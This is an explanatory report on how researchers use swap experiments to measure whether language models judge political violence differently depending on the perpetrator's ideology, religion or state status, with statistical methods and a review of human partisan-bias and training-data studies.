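# Ideological and identity asymmetries in language model judgments of political violence

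## How a swap experiment works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them about bombings and assassinations, and *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) notes growing interest in using language models to sort reports of armed conflict. The models' answers may be harsher when one side commits a violent act than when the other side commits the same act. Researchers look for this double standard with a swap experiment. They give a model two descriptions of the same violent act that differ only in the identity of the perpetrator, and compare the answers.

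A researcher might invent this case: "At two in the morning a left-wing activist broke a window at a political party's local office, poured petrol inside and lit it. The fire destroyed the ground floor, and a caretaker needed treatment for smoke." A second description is identical except that the activist is right-wing. The two texts form a matched pair. To study religion, the researcher can make the activist a Muslim man, a Christian man or a man with no religion. To compare governments with their opponents, the researcher can make the arsonists soldiers of the national army in one text and fighters of a rebel movement in the other. Soldiers and police who act for a recognized government are called state actors. Organized forces outside government control, such as rebel movements and militias, are called armed groups.

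After each text the researcher puts the same question, for example "Was this act justified?" Whatever the model returns is its verdict.

### What the experiment observes

A chat model's judgments come from two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. The resulting model can plausibly continue a news report or a manifesto, but it does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into a chat model by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or written principles. Either stage can introduce a double standard. Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, name both the open web and the preferences of human raters as sources of bias. A swap experiment on a finished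 chat model measures the combined effect of both stages and cannot by itself show which one is responsible.

Researchers can ask a model for its verdict as a number, a label or free text. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten chat models to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Muki and Owolabi instead used a fixed list of labels, having models sort reports from Nigeria and Cameroon into six types of event, including battles and violence against civilians. Researchers can also ask for a simple yes or no, or let the model write freely and grade the text afterwards.

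A yes-or-no answer can hide small differences in probability. If changing a label lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model will still usually answer "yes", and a count of changed answers will usually not show the difference. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness in the common measures. Where a developer discloses the model's probabilities, researchers can compare them directly. For closed models such as Claude, they have to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

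Models sometimes refuse to answer, and how researchers treat refusals can decide the result. Bolzoni and Capraro put each question 50 times and left refusals as empty cells, reasoning that standard statistical procedures can handle missing data. For Claude Fable 5, they got 50 answers about abusing a man but only 34 about abusing a woman. Empty cells are harmless when refusals are spread evenly across the conditions, but here they were not. In *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, coders count a refusal as a non-violent completion, so a model that frequently refuses looks unprejudiced. A large share of answers can be missing. In *PolBiX* (2025), a German study of fact-checking by Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick gave no valid answer to 15% of prompts, and that share rose to 92% when the researchers added a sentence asking for objectivity.

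It is safer to count refusals as a separate outcome, report the refusal rate for each identity, and recompute the result twice, first counting every refusal as one judgment and then as the other. If a model refuses 20 of 200 descriptions under one label and none under the other, the choice of how to count refusals can alone change the difference between the labels by ten percentage points.

### Four measures

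Let there be $N$ matched pairs, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the verdicts on pair $i$ with identity A (say, right-wing) and identity B (left-wing). Where the verdict is a severity score, the signed gap is the average difference:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)$$

A positive $G$ means harsher verdicts on A. For a yes or no, the researcher codes condemnation as 1 and its absence as 0, and $G$ becomes a difference between two percentages. The absolute gap drops the direction:

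$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i - b_i|$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes at all. In the formula the bracket equals 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

For the control flip rate, the researcher leaves the identity alone and makes an edit that should not matter, such as "stated" for "said". If $a_i'$ is the verdict after that edit,

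$$F_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_i']$$

The signed gap measures whether a model favours one side overall, while the absolute gap measures how much its judgments change in either direction when the sides are swapped. A model that is harsher on the left in half the stories and harsher on the right by the same amount in the other half has a signed gap of zero and a large absolute gap. It favours neither side overall, though one might call it erratic or sensitive to the details of each story.

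The absolute gap has a defect that is easy to overlook. It is positive even for a model with no double standard whatever, because most chat models vary their answers from one run to the next. Suppose that the two scores in a pair are independent and normally distributed around the same mean, each with standard deviation $s$. Their difference then has mean zero and variance $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$, which gives a standard deviation of $\sigma = s\sqrt{2}$. The average size of such a difference is

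$$E|a_i-b_i| = 2\int_0^{\infty}\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

If severity scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, an impartial model will show an absolute gap of about 0.9 points. Adding more pairs makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to zero. Averaging 25 runs per description reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 and the spurious gap to 0.18. The signed gap will be close to zero for an impartial model even with one run per description, with a standard error of 0.08 for 200 pairs.

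The result does not depend on a normal distribution. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) considers measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between social groups, and proves that averages of absolute deviations overstate the true disparity whenever the underlying estimates are noisy. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates the size of the effect for samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from another. When both groups have a true rate of 50%, the estimated absolute gap averages 1.99 percentage points. When the true gap is 5 points, the overstatement falls to 0.04 points. Noise therefore inflates the absolute gap most when the model is even-handed, so an audit that reports only absolute gaps will rarely find that a model is even-handed.

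### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher builds 200 matched pairs about attacks like the arson above and asks a model whether each attack was justified, yes or no. "No" counts as condemnation.

| | Left-wing label: condemnation | Left-wing label: no condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-wing label: condemnation** | 120 | 30 |
| **Right-wing label: no condemnation** | 12 | 38 |

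The model condemns 150 of the 200 acts (75%) with the right-wing label and 132 (66%) with the left-wing label, a signed gap of 9 percentage points. The flip rate is (30 + 12)/200, or 21%.

Could chance produce the gap? The 158 pairs with matching verdicts say nothing about direction, and McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, leaves them out. It asks whether the 42 disagreements could plausibly have split 30 to 12 if each were the toss of a fair coin. The statistic is

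$$\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = \frac{18^2}{42} \approx 7.7$$

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and values of 7.7 or more about 0.6% of the time. If a researcher ignored the pairing and treated the two columns of answers as unrelated samples, 150 of 200 against 132 of 200, the statistic would be about 3.9, barely past the threshold. If the 42 disagreements had split 21 to 21, the flip rate would still be 21%, but the signed gap and the test statistic would both be zero.

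McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs made from ten stories by changing the street names contain far less information than pairs made from two hundred separate stories, so the unadjusted test will overstate the evidence.

### What an edit does on its own

A flip rate of 21% can be interpreted only by comparing it with how often the model changes its answer when nothing of substance changes. Yang and colleagues showed why, using 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

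A researcher who wants to change only the attacker's politics has to do so by changing words. In causal inference terms, every edit is therefore a compound treatment, because it changes the text's length, rhythm and word frequencies along with the attacker's identity. A control edit estimates the effect of those textual changes alone.

The control must change about as much text as the swap does. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase from 5% to 60% of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and on one medical question the flip rate rose from 6% to 14%. A control that changes much more or less text than the swap will therefore make the swap's effect look too small or too large. Repeating the unchanged prompt and measuring how much the answers vary is not enough either. In the same paper, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded that random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared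 when compared with paraphrases instead.

Studies differ in how they build control swaps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, estimated a control flip rate of about 5% from 300 pairs that differed in punctuation or a single synonym. They also replaced random words of equal length in the same part of the text, 20 times per case, to check that the targeted swap had a larger effect than an arbitrary one. Muki and Owolabi exchanged reporting verbs, days of the week, time words such as "later" and "afterwards", and numerals such as "two" and "three". Swapping numerals is defensible when the verdict is a type of event, but it would be a poor control for a severity score, since an attack with three victims is worse than one with two. Their control flip rates for the Cameroonian reports ranged from 0% in one model to 26.7% in another. These rates are very imprecise because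 the control set was small, and the confidence interval for the second runs from 7.8% to 55.1%.

No paraphrase preserves meaning perfectly, so the control flip rate may include some justified changes of verdict and set the bar too high. Yang and colleagues accept this objection, and read a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from its control, which is weaker than proof of no effect. They also found a case where the flip rate barely detected a real effect. When they changed the gender in short biographies and asked whether the person was a professor or a nurse, the flip rate exceeded the control's by only 0.7 percentage points, yet the model's odds shifted consistently towards "nurse" for women. A researcher who suspects a shift in one direction should therefore test the signed gap as well as the flip rate.

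### Choosing the words

Swap experiments usually use names to signal race. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, change "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington" and leave everything else the same. Names work badly for political violence. Hardly any name marks its bearer as left-wing, and a name that suggests a religion usually suggests an ethnic origin too, so a difference in how the model judges two names could reflect either. An identity noun such as "a Muslim man" states the identity directly, but it also draws attention to it, because mentioning an arsonist's religion implies that religion had something to do with the fire.

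Political nouns are harder to swap than pronouns because, as Jakob and colleagues observe, political identifiers are less well defined and less interchangeable than "he" and "she". "Antifascist" and "neo-Nazi" are not mirror images, and neither are "environmentalist" and "nationalist". Jakob and colleagues exchanged politically coloured words for counterparts in 3,677 German claims and kept only the pairs that two readers, one after the other, judged factually the same, which left about a quarter. Five annotators then judged whether each exchange moved the claim to the left or the right, and their agreement was 0.224 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Left-wing activist" and "right-wing activist" at least share a form, but a reader may still picture one as more extreme than the other.

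Replacing the name of a state actor can change the correct answer. Muki and Owolabi replace "Police" with "Unidentified Armed Group", which adds that the group is armed and that its identity is unknown. Their events come from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), whose staff code reports of violence around the world. ACLED classifies a clash as a battle based partly on whether an organized armed group took part, which is unclear when the group is unidentified. A model that changes its label after such a swap may therefore be applying the rules correctly.

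When the actor is swapped, the rest of the sentence has to stay the same. This is difficult because ordinary English tends to use different verbs for different actors, such as "engage" for soldiers and "attack" for militants. If the verb changes with the actor, the experimenter can't tell which of them changed the label. Muki and Owolabi found that adding the single word "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed the label in 21.1% of cases, against 4.4% for neutral edits.

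How the question is asked matters as well as the story. Bolzoni and Capraro required a number from 1 to 7 with no explanation. Jakob and colleagues required "True" or "False" even when it was difficult to decide. Such instructions make answers easy to count but prevent a model from hedging as it normally would. A sound experiment asks the question in several ways and checks that the gap remains.

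Studies also differ in how many times they ask each question, which matters because most models pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Basu and Chakraborty kept it at 0.1 or below and asked once per version. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.7 and took the majority of three answers. Bolzoni and Capraro left the default settings in place and asked 50 times, each time in a fresh temporary chat so that no earlier answer could influence the next. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 in all 200 of their runs, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 in all of its runs. Fifty identical answers to one question amount to one observation. A model already at the end of the scale also has no room to show a gap, so a gap of zero is uninformative. Varying the story or using a finer scale provides more information than repeating the same question more times.

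Finally, the researcher can present the two descriptions in separate conversations or side by side in one. Basu and Chakraborty, like most in this field, present them separately. Side-by-side presentation reveals the purpose of the test, because the model can see that only one word differs, and a model trained to appear fair can easily judge the two alike. The result shows what standard the model states when someone draws attention to the comparison. But a user who asks about last night's arson mentions only one arsonist, and only the separate design reproduces that situation. Researchers who use the side-by-side design should reverse the order in half the trials, since a text's position can affect its score.

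### Crossing perpetrator and victim

The arson example omits which party's office burned. A reader will fill that in, and a model very likely will too. If the arsonist is left-wing, the natural guess is a right-wing party's office, and vice versa. The swap then changes both the attacker and the probable victim, and either could cause a difference in the verdicts. Naming the party that real events suggest makes the change of victim explicit, but the swap still changes both.

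The remedy is a 2×2 design that pairs each kind of attacker with each kind of target. The table shows severity scores out of 10 from two imaginary models.

| Attacker and target | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing attacker, right-wing party | 7 | 7 |
| Right-wing attacker, left-wing party | 8 | 8 |
| Left-wing attacker, left-wing party | 7 | 8 |
| Right-wing attacker, right-wing party | 8 | 7 |

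Only Model 1 is harsher on right-wing attackers. Model 2 gives every attack on a left-wing party an 8 and every attack on a right-wing party a 7, regardless of who attacks. An experimenter who tested only the top two rows, which resemble cases in the news, would find the same one-point gap in both models and wrongly conclude that both are harsher on right-wing attackers.

Write $Y_{RL}$ for the average score when a right-wing attacker strikes a left-wing party, and so on, with the attacker always first. The effects of perpetrator and victim are then

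$$E_{\text{perp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{RL}+Y_{RR})-(Y_{LL}+Y_{LR})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{vict}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{RL}+Y_{LL})-(Y_{RR}+Y_{LR})\big]$$

The two effects add up to $Y_{RL}-Y_{LR}$, the gap between the top two rows. The simple comparison therefore measures only their sum, not how much each contributes. The effects can even cancel, so a model could have a double standard about attackers and an opposite one about victims but show no gap.

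A crossed design can also detect effects that appear only when two factors are combined. Bolzoni and Capraro crossed the sex of the victim with the type of violence. On a scale where the maximum score of 7 meant strong agreement that the act was acceptable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 7 to torturing a woman, torturing a man and abusing a man, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman. If they had asked only about torture, they would have found that the victim's sex made no difference to this model's scores.

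The other comparisons need the same treatment. The texts should show a Muslim and a Christian attacker each striking a mosque and a church, and soldiers and rebels each burning the offices of a ruling party and of its opposition. Some of these combinations are odd. A left-wing activist who sets fire to a left-wing party's office suggests a feud or a staged attack, and the model may be judging that story instead. Researchers can partly address this by stating the motive in all four texts, or by adding a target with no obvious politics, such as a bus depot, to see whether the perpetrator effect holds there too.

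### Designs that resemble a swap

Commentators often cite three other kinds of study as if they were swap experiments. Each can be good research on its own question.

One design compares a model's verdicts on different real events. Muki and Owolabi took 1,000 ACLED reports per country, half of them about state actors, and measured how often each model applied the label "violence against civilians". In the Nigerian data, one model used it 36 percentage points less often for state actors. But the two halves of the sample describe different acts, and armed groups may have attacked civilians in more of them. The paper's own figures suggest that they did. Muki and Owolabi's own model, trained specifically on African conflict reports, agreed with ACLED's coders on 97.2% of the Nigerian events and still showed a gap of about 31 points. Its 28 errors, spread over two groups of 500, could account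 for at most 6 of those points, so the rest comes from differences between the events. The paper also includes a true swap, which replaces the actor within a report. For Cameroon, the changes in verdict after these swaps were statistically indistinguishable from those after neutral edits.

Another design asks, directly or indirectly, which group is more violent. In *MIRAGE* the model completes a text about a member of some group, and human coders mark the completion as violent if it casts that person or group as a perpetrator or ties it to words like "terrorist" or "bomber". This measures an association, since the model isn't given a fixed act to judge. Basu and Chakraborty use a hiring example to argue that a model's associations can differ from its judgments. A model may link "nurse" with "female" and still treat male and female applicants alike, or it may pass every test of association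 and still change its decision when the applicant's name changes. A direct question about which group commits more attacks is different because it concerns a base rate, how often a group actually commits such acts, and may have a correct answer.

The remaining design that resembles a swap experiment assigns the identity to the model itself. Myers and Gao presented six models with ten everyday conflicts and told them to answer "as if you are" a person of a given race, age and US county, which made 1,080 prompts per model. The attacker's identity is not part of this design. The answers show how the model predicts such a person would react to provocation, and a model could make crude predictions about that while still judging all offenders alike.

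A single study can combine several of these features. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and converted each verdict into a severity score from 0 (acquittal) to 15. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, set each juror's politics, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, so any difference between liberal and conservative jurors is a persona effect. The comparison between defendants is closer to a swap. Wu kept the facts and evidence of each case constant and created two defendants for it, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. However, a model also wrote a separate statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant, so the background and the plea change together. The trials without statements are closer to a matched pair, although the defendant's whole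 biography still changes at once.

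## Human double standards about political violence and the text models learn from

A model's double standard may come from people, who write the text that models learn from and often rate the models' answers. Political scientists have tested people for double standards with experiments that swap the ideology or identity of those involved and keep the act the same.

### The attacker's party and the victim's

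Phillips, Munis and colleagues (2025), in *When Push Comes to Shove*, asked Americans to imagine a protest in their state's capital that turned violent and ended in arrests. They used a conjoint experiment, in which a computer picks each detail of a description at random so that researchers can estimate each detail's effect separately. The arrested person had attacked a small business, a government building, a counter-protester or a police officer, at one of three levels of severity that ranged from graffiti and threats to arson and serious injury with a weapon. The person's party, age, race, gender, occupation and family circumstances also varied. Random assignment gives Democratic and Republican perpetrators the same mix of acts on average, although respondents did not judge matched pairs.

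In the 2023 sentencing version, 3,402 people each judged five perpetrators. They gave members of the opposing party about four months more in jail than members of their own, and were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to jail them at all. The act itself mattered far more. Sentences averaged just under a year for the mildest acts and 4.1 years for the gravest. *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts of political violence* (Dolan, 2026) includes a similar comparison from Phillips, in which injuring a police officer with a deadly weapon, rather than threatening one, adds four years to the sentence, compared with four months for belonging to the other party.

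The mean sentence was 2.1 years but the median was only about four months. A minority of very long sentences therefore pulls the averages up, and the four-month gap in the averages does not describe what a typical respondent did. Phillips and colleagues left out the cause of the protest, which they acknowledge may have led them to underestimate the effect of identity. They also did not include extremist groups or crimes as grave as mass murder.

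In the other version, from 2022, 3,065 people saw perpetrators in pairs and had to choose one to go free, so they could not appear fair by punishing everyone harshly. Respondents were 6 percentage points more likely to release a member of their own party than a member of the other. Those with the least partisan hostility showed no such preference. The preference appeared once people rated their own party about 25 points warmer than the opposing one on scales from 0 to 100.

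Democrats and Republicans ranked the acts in much the same order. When they disagreed, it was usually because of the target. Republicans gave sentences 8.5 months longer than Democrats did for punching a police officer and 8.3 months longer for burning down a small business. Both differences are about twice as large as the gap related to the perpetrator's party. They are exceptions, since only 5 of 24 such comparisons in the sentencing version were statistically significant.

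The size of the partisan bias also depended on the question. When Phillips and colleagues asked how likely it was that each perpetrator had been protesting for a good cause, respondents favoured their own party more strongly than they did in sentencing. The two answers were only weakly correlated (−0.155). People can sympathize with a cause and still want its violent supporters in jail. If models have learned the same pattern, their answers will show a larger partisan gap on questions about motives than on questions about punishment.

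In *Partisan Bias in Episodes of Political Violence*, Zyla (2024) varied the victim's party instead. American participants read an invented story about a student who had sent a professor death threats and published the professor's private details online. The student called the professor a Democrat, a Republican or, in the control version, something neutral such as "political". Participants wanted significantly harsher penalties when the victim belonged to their own party. When the victim belonged to the other party, their answers resembled those of the control group. Measures taken afterwards suggested that anxiety may link shared party to harsher penalties, but did not support the same role for anger or strength of party identity.

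Zyla's participants judged violence against their own side more severely than in the neutral version, but they did not judge violence against the other side more leniently. Either bias would have produced a gap between the two party labels, so Zyla needed the neutral version to tell them apart. Experiments on models need an unlabelled version for the same reason. However, the study did not state the student's own party, and participants may have guessed it from the choice of victim, so some of the extra severity could reflect hostility to a presumed opponent.

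### What people call terrorism

Huff and Kertzer (2017) showed 1,400 American adults summaries of violent incidents and asked whether each was an act of terrorism. They randomly varied the tactic, casualties, target, location, motive and perpetrator, and described some perpetrators as Muslim. Tactics mattered more than deaths. Respondents were more likely to label a bombing that hurt nobody as terrorism than a shooting that killed two people. Whether the target was civilian or military made little difference, although that distinction is central to contemporary legal definitions of terrorism.

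Huff and Kertzer then used the answers to predict how Americans would label one event under different descriptions. For a shooting like the one in Las Vegas in 2017, they obtained these figures:

| Description of the gunman | Predicted chance of the label "terrorism" |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Policy goals | 66% |
| Policy goals, and Muslim | 73% |

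The last two rows come closest to a swap because only the religion changes, which adds 7 percentage points. Motive has a much larger effect, with policy goals adding 18 points compared with an unclear motive. A political motive is a legitimate reason to call an act terrorism, because most definitions require one. But reporters often do not know the motive for days or weeks, and in the meantime they choose which details to mention. For the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, Huff and Kertzer calculated that this choice could move the predicted figure from around 30% to 82%. A writer who mentions one attacker's mental illness and another's religion and politics can therefore produce a wide gap without applying a different standard to the same facts.

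People also disagree about whether governments can commit political violence. In a survey described in Good Authority's *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is*, Republicans were 13 percentage points less likely than Democrats to apply the term to "detaining or imprisoning people for political reasons", though a clear supermajority of Republicans did apply it. The survey question did not ask about the same detention by an armed group, so the gap between the parties does not show whether either one holds governments to a different standard.

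### Reactions to three killings

Experiments use invented incidents, but *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (Chang, 2026) examined what people wrote about three real ones. In October 2020 an attacker beheaded Samuel Paty, a French teacher who had used caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad in a class on freedom of expression. In September 2025 a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In February 2026 Quentin Deranque, a French far-right activist, died of injuries from a clash between far-right and left-wing groups in Lyon. Chang sampled 2,000 public Facebook and Instagram posts about each man and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify them. The model labelled 92.4% of the posts about Paty as condemnation, compared with 65.2% for Kirk and 77.3% for Deranque.

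Chang's explanation is that French civic institutions sustain a norm against political violence that holds whoever the victim is, while Americans judge along party lines. The comparison cannot establish this, because the three killings differ in country, language, year, method and the victim's role. Chang notes that they also differed in national prominence and that the platforms changed between 2020 and 2026. Only one case is American. Both activists were on the right, so the figures cannot show whether people condemn an attack on the left more or less readily.

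Condemnation of Kirk's killing was lower, but few posts approved of it. GPT-4o-mini classified 27.6% of the posts about his killing as expressing no clear judgment, and no more than 5% on either platform as justifying it.

The classification is a weak point. When Chang checked 100 posts about Paty by hand, GPT-4o-mini's moral label matched the human coder's for only 34. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had labelled 92 of those posts as condemnation, in line with its rate for the whole sample. The human coder could then have found condemnation in at most 42 posts, made up of the 34 on which they agreed and the 8 that GPT-4o-mini labelled as something else. For Kirk, the two agreed on 50 posts out of 100, which is too few to give a useful estimate of the human figure. It is therefore uncertain which case drew the higher rate of condemnation. GPT-4o-mini is also a chat model, and if it is more likely to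 label a post as condemnation when the victim is a teacher than when the victim is an activist, its own double standard will appear in the results as a human one.

### Extremist text in training data

Human attitudes can reach a model through at least three kinds of training text: texts that advocate violence, news coverage that gives some attackers far more attention than others, and the ordinary partisan judgments of people who do not advocate violence.

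To measure the amount of advocacy directly, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text used to train the OLMo family of open models. Most of Dolma comes from widely used collections of web pages, so the researchers think it highly probable that most general-purpose models were trained on the same documents.

The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random and had four mid-sized models judge whether each was extremist. They used the British government's definition, which centres on attempts to destroy rights or democracy, and one each from the scholars J. M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Berger's definition centres on hostility to an out-group, while Schmid's lists traits such as intolerance and a readiness to use violence. To check consistency, they also gave each model all three definitions at once, which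 should catch more documents than any single one. Llama 3.3 failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 under all three. Gemma 4, the most cautious, flagged 390 under the combined prompt, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of those.

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 confirmed texts, ten for each definition. Ten contained extremist narratives, and six more were hate speech without such narratives. The rest included news reports, harsh partisan writing and foreign political disputes that Mattheis could not classify without more context. About half of the confirmed documents therefore contained extremist narratives or hate speech, or roughly 100 in 200,000 (1 in 2,000). Excluding hate speech would lower the rate to about 1 in 2,800. Dolma holds about 5 billion documents other than computer code. Even after allowing for a tenfold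 overcount, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that it contains hundreds of thousands of harmful documents.

The researchers call 1 in 2,000 a lower bound because they never re-examined the documents that the models had initially rejected, some of which were probably extremist. Blocking notorious websites would have removed few of the texts they found, because the 16 extremist and hateful documents came from 16 different sites, many of them ordinary message boards and information pages.

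Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. The tenth, a long account of radicalization, was left-wing. Because the sample is so small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the right-wing share runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The absence of jihadist texts may reflect technology platforms' success in removing material from banned organizations, as Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest. The restriction to English may also have contributed. Models chose the documents that Mattheis read, so if those models detect right-wing extremism more easily than left-wing extremism, the sample will exaggerate the imbalance.

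How such texts affect a model's verdicts is still a matter of inference. A manifesto that praises an attack on a mosque might make a model more tolerant of right-wing attackers. It might equally make the model harsher by strengthening the link between the far right and violence, especially if later training teaches the model to reject such material. Nikolaev and Mattheis measured how common the texts are, which is not enough to predict even the direction of a signed gap.

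### Uneven news coverage

Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019), in *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, counted articles about all 136 terrorist attacks or series of attacks in the United States between 2006 and 2015 that appear in the Global Terrorism Database. They searched American newspapers and CNN's website and kept 3,541 articles that were mainly about one of the attacks. Muslims carried out 17 of the 136 (12.5%), but these drew 50.4% of the articles. Attacks by Muslims averaged about 105 articles each, compared with about 15 for the others.

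Some of this difference has ordinary causes. An arrest leads to a trial, which produces more articles, and deadlier attacks attract more attention. After adjusting for arrests, deaths and whether the target was governmental, Kearns and colleagues still found 357% more coverage of attacks by Muslims than of other attacks, or about 4.6 times as much. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 17 attacks, and its standard error implies a range from roughly twice to ten times as much.

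Unsolved attacks account for part of the gap. The main analysis groups them with attacks by non-Muslims, and attacks with no known individual or group responsible receive about 70% less coverage. Adjusting for them reduces the gap to between 214% and 233%. Leaving out the two most heavily covered attacks, the Boston Marathon bombing and the Fort Hood shooting, barely changes the main result, which becomes 369%.

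The study could not compare identical attacks that differed only in the attacker's religion, so attacks by Muslims may have been more newsworthy in ways that its statistical adjustments miss. It also measures the amount of coverage, not its tone. Kearns and colleagues cite earlier research on tone, which found that American media tend to portray domestic terrorists as mentally ill individuals and Islamist ones as a hostile outside force. Huff and Kertzer's figures suggest how much such framing could matter. Their mentally ill gunman and their Muslim gunman with policy goals are 38 percentage points apart, and religion by itself accounts for only 7 of those points.

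The database defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors, so the comparison excludes violence by governments. Writers who follow the same convention will rarely call a government's bombing terrorism, whatever they think of it, and a model trained on their text may learn the convention.

Muslim attackers appear in half of these 3,541 articles, four times their share of the attacks. A model trained only on these articles could easily overestimate how many attacks Muslims commit, and this may be one source of the association between Muslims and violence that researchers have found in model output. However, real training data contain far more than American newspapers, and Kearns and colleagues did not examine any training data. Overestimating Muslims' share of attacks also does not necessarily change how a model judges a given act.

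### Ordinary partisan judgment

Extremist documents are rare, but people who would never endorse a bombing write about politics constantly, and the experiments show that many of them judge their own side somewhat more leniently. Phillips and colleagues measured this tendency in survey respondents. The claim that models learn it is again an inference.

Human partisan bias differs in one important way from the bias that a swap experiment looks for in a model. It depends on who is judging. Suppose that left-wing and right-wing authors each add the same amount $d$ to their verdicts on opponents, and that a model learns the average of what they write. If left-wing authors produce a share $p$ of the relevant text, the model's signed gap, counting harshness towards the right as positive, is

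$$G = p\,d-(1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

If each side writes half the text, the gap is zero even though every author is biased. If left-wing authors write 60% of the text and $d$ is four months in jail, the gap is 0.8 months, a fifth of the authors' own gap. A model trained on thoroughly partisan text could therefore be nearly even-handed, or it could lean towards whichever side writes more.

This calculation is deliberately crude. The angriest partisans may write the most, and in Phillips and colleagues' release experiment they also had the strongest double standard. Models also do more than average their sources, because they can learn to recognize a left-wing or right-wing author and continue the text from the same political viewpoint. To put real numbers into the formula, researchers would have to measure how partisan writers in a training collection judge violence by each side. Nikolaev and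 Mattheis know of only a handful of studies that connect models' political leanings with the composition of their training data.

Ratings concentrate the same problem, because a few thousand people can supply them. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults, and found that people of different parties and social groups evaluated the same image differently. People preparing training data usually keep the majority's label and treat disagreement as error. Sirotkina argues that for political material this favours whichever group supplies the most raters. The study compared raters but did not vary the perpetrators or test chat models. Still, if a modest majority of a developer's raters favour one side when they compare answers about an arson or an assassination, majority voting can turn that imbalance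 into a consistent preference in the data.

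## Left-wing and right-wing perpetrators

Many Americans judge their own party's violence a little more leniently than the other party's, and chat models may have learned to do the same from their writing. However, as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a swap experiment that tests current chat models with left-wing and right-wing perpetrators, so we have no estimate of the size or direction of any gap.

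*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in descriptions of the same military conduct, then has the model classify the act under the law, rate its severity, and defend each country in turn. Researchers could use the same four tasks to compare a left-wing and a right-wing militia. In published work so far, they have compared different acts, asked which side probably committed an act, changed the target instead of the attacker, or measured opinions on policy.

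### Scores for presidents' actions

The most recent study that seems to compare the parties is about government policy. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of the last four US administrations, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Three of the five were Claude models (Sonnet 5, and Opus 5 at two effort settings), and the others were Gemini Flash 3.6 and Mistral's Vibe. They scored each action from −5 to +5 for its net effect on the flourishing of the American population over 50 years. The Obama administration averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first term −0.67 and his second −2.95. All five configurations ranked the administrations in that order.

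The 5.6-point difference between Obama and Trump's second term is not a signed gap, because Vasilyev never attributes one president's action to another. Obama's list includes the rescue of the car industry, and the second Trump list includes mass deportation and the pardons of January 6 offenders. A model that ignored party could easily score these actions differently. Party may also have affected the scores, because the prompt named the administration beside every action and Vasilyev did not test whether the name made a difference. The prompt told the models to judge each action on its own merits, apart from any overall view of the administration, but nobody checked whether they did.

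The wording of the list is another difficulty. Vasilyev selected the actions with help from Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested. The entry for the first Trump administration's pandemic response begins "Downplaying of the virus", while the entry for Biden's vaccination campaign mentions "several hundred thousand US lives saved". Both descriptions may be accurate, but each already contains much of the answer to whether the action did good.

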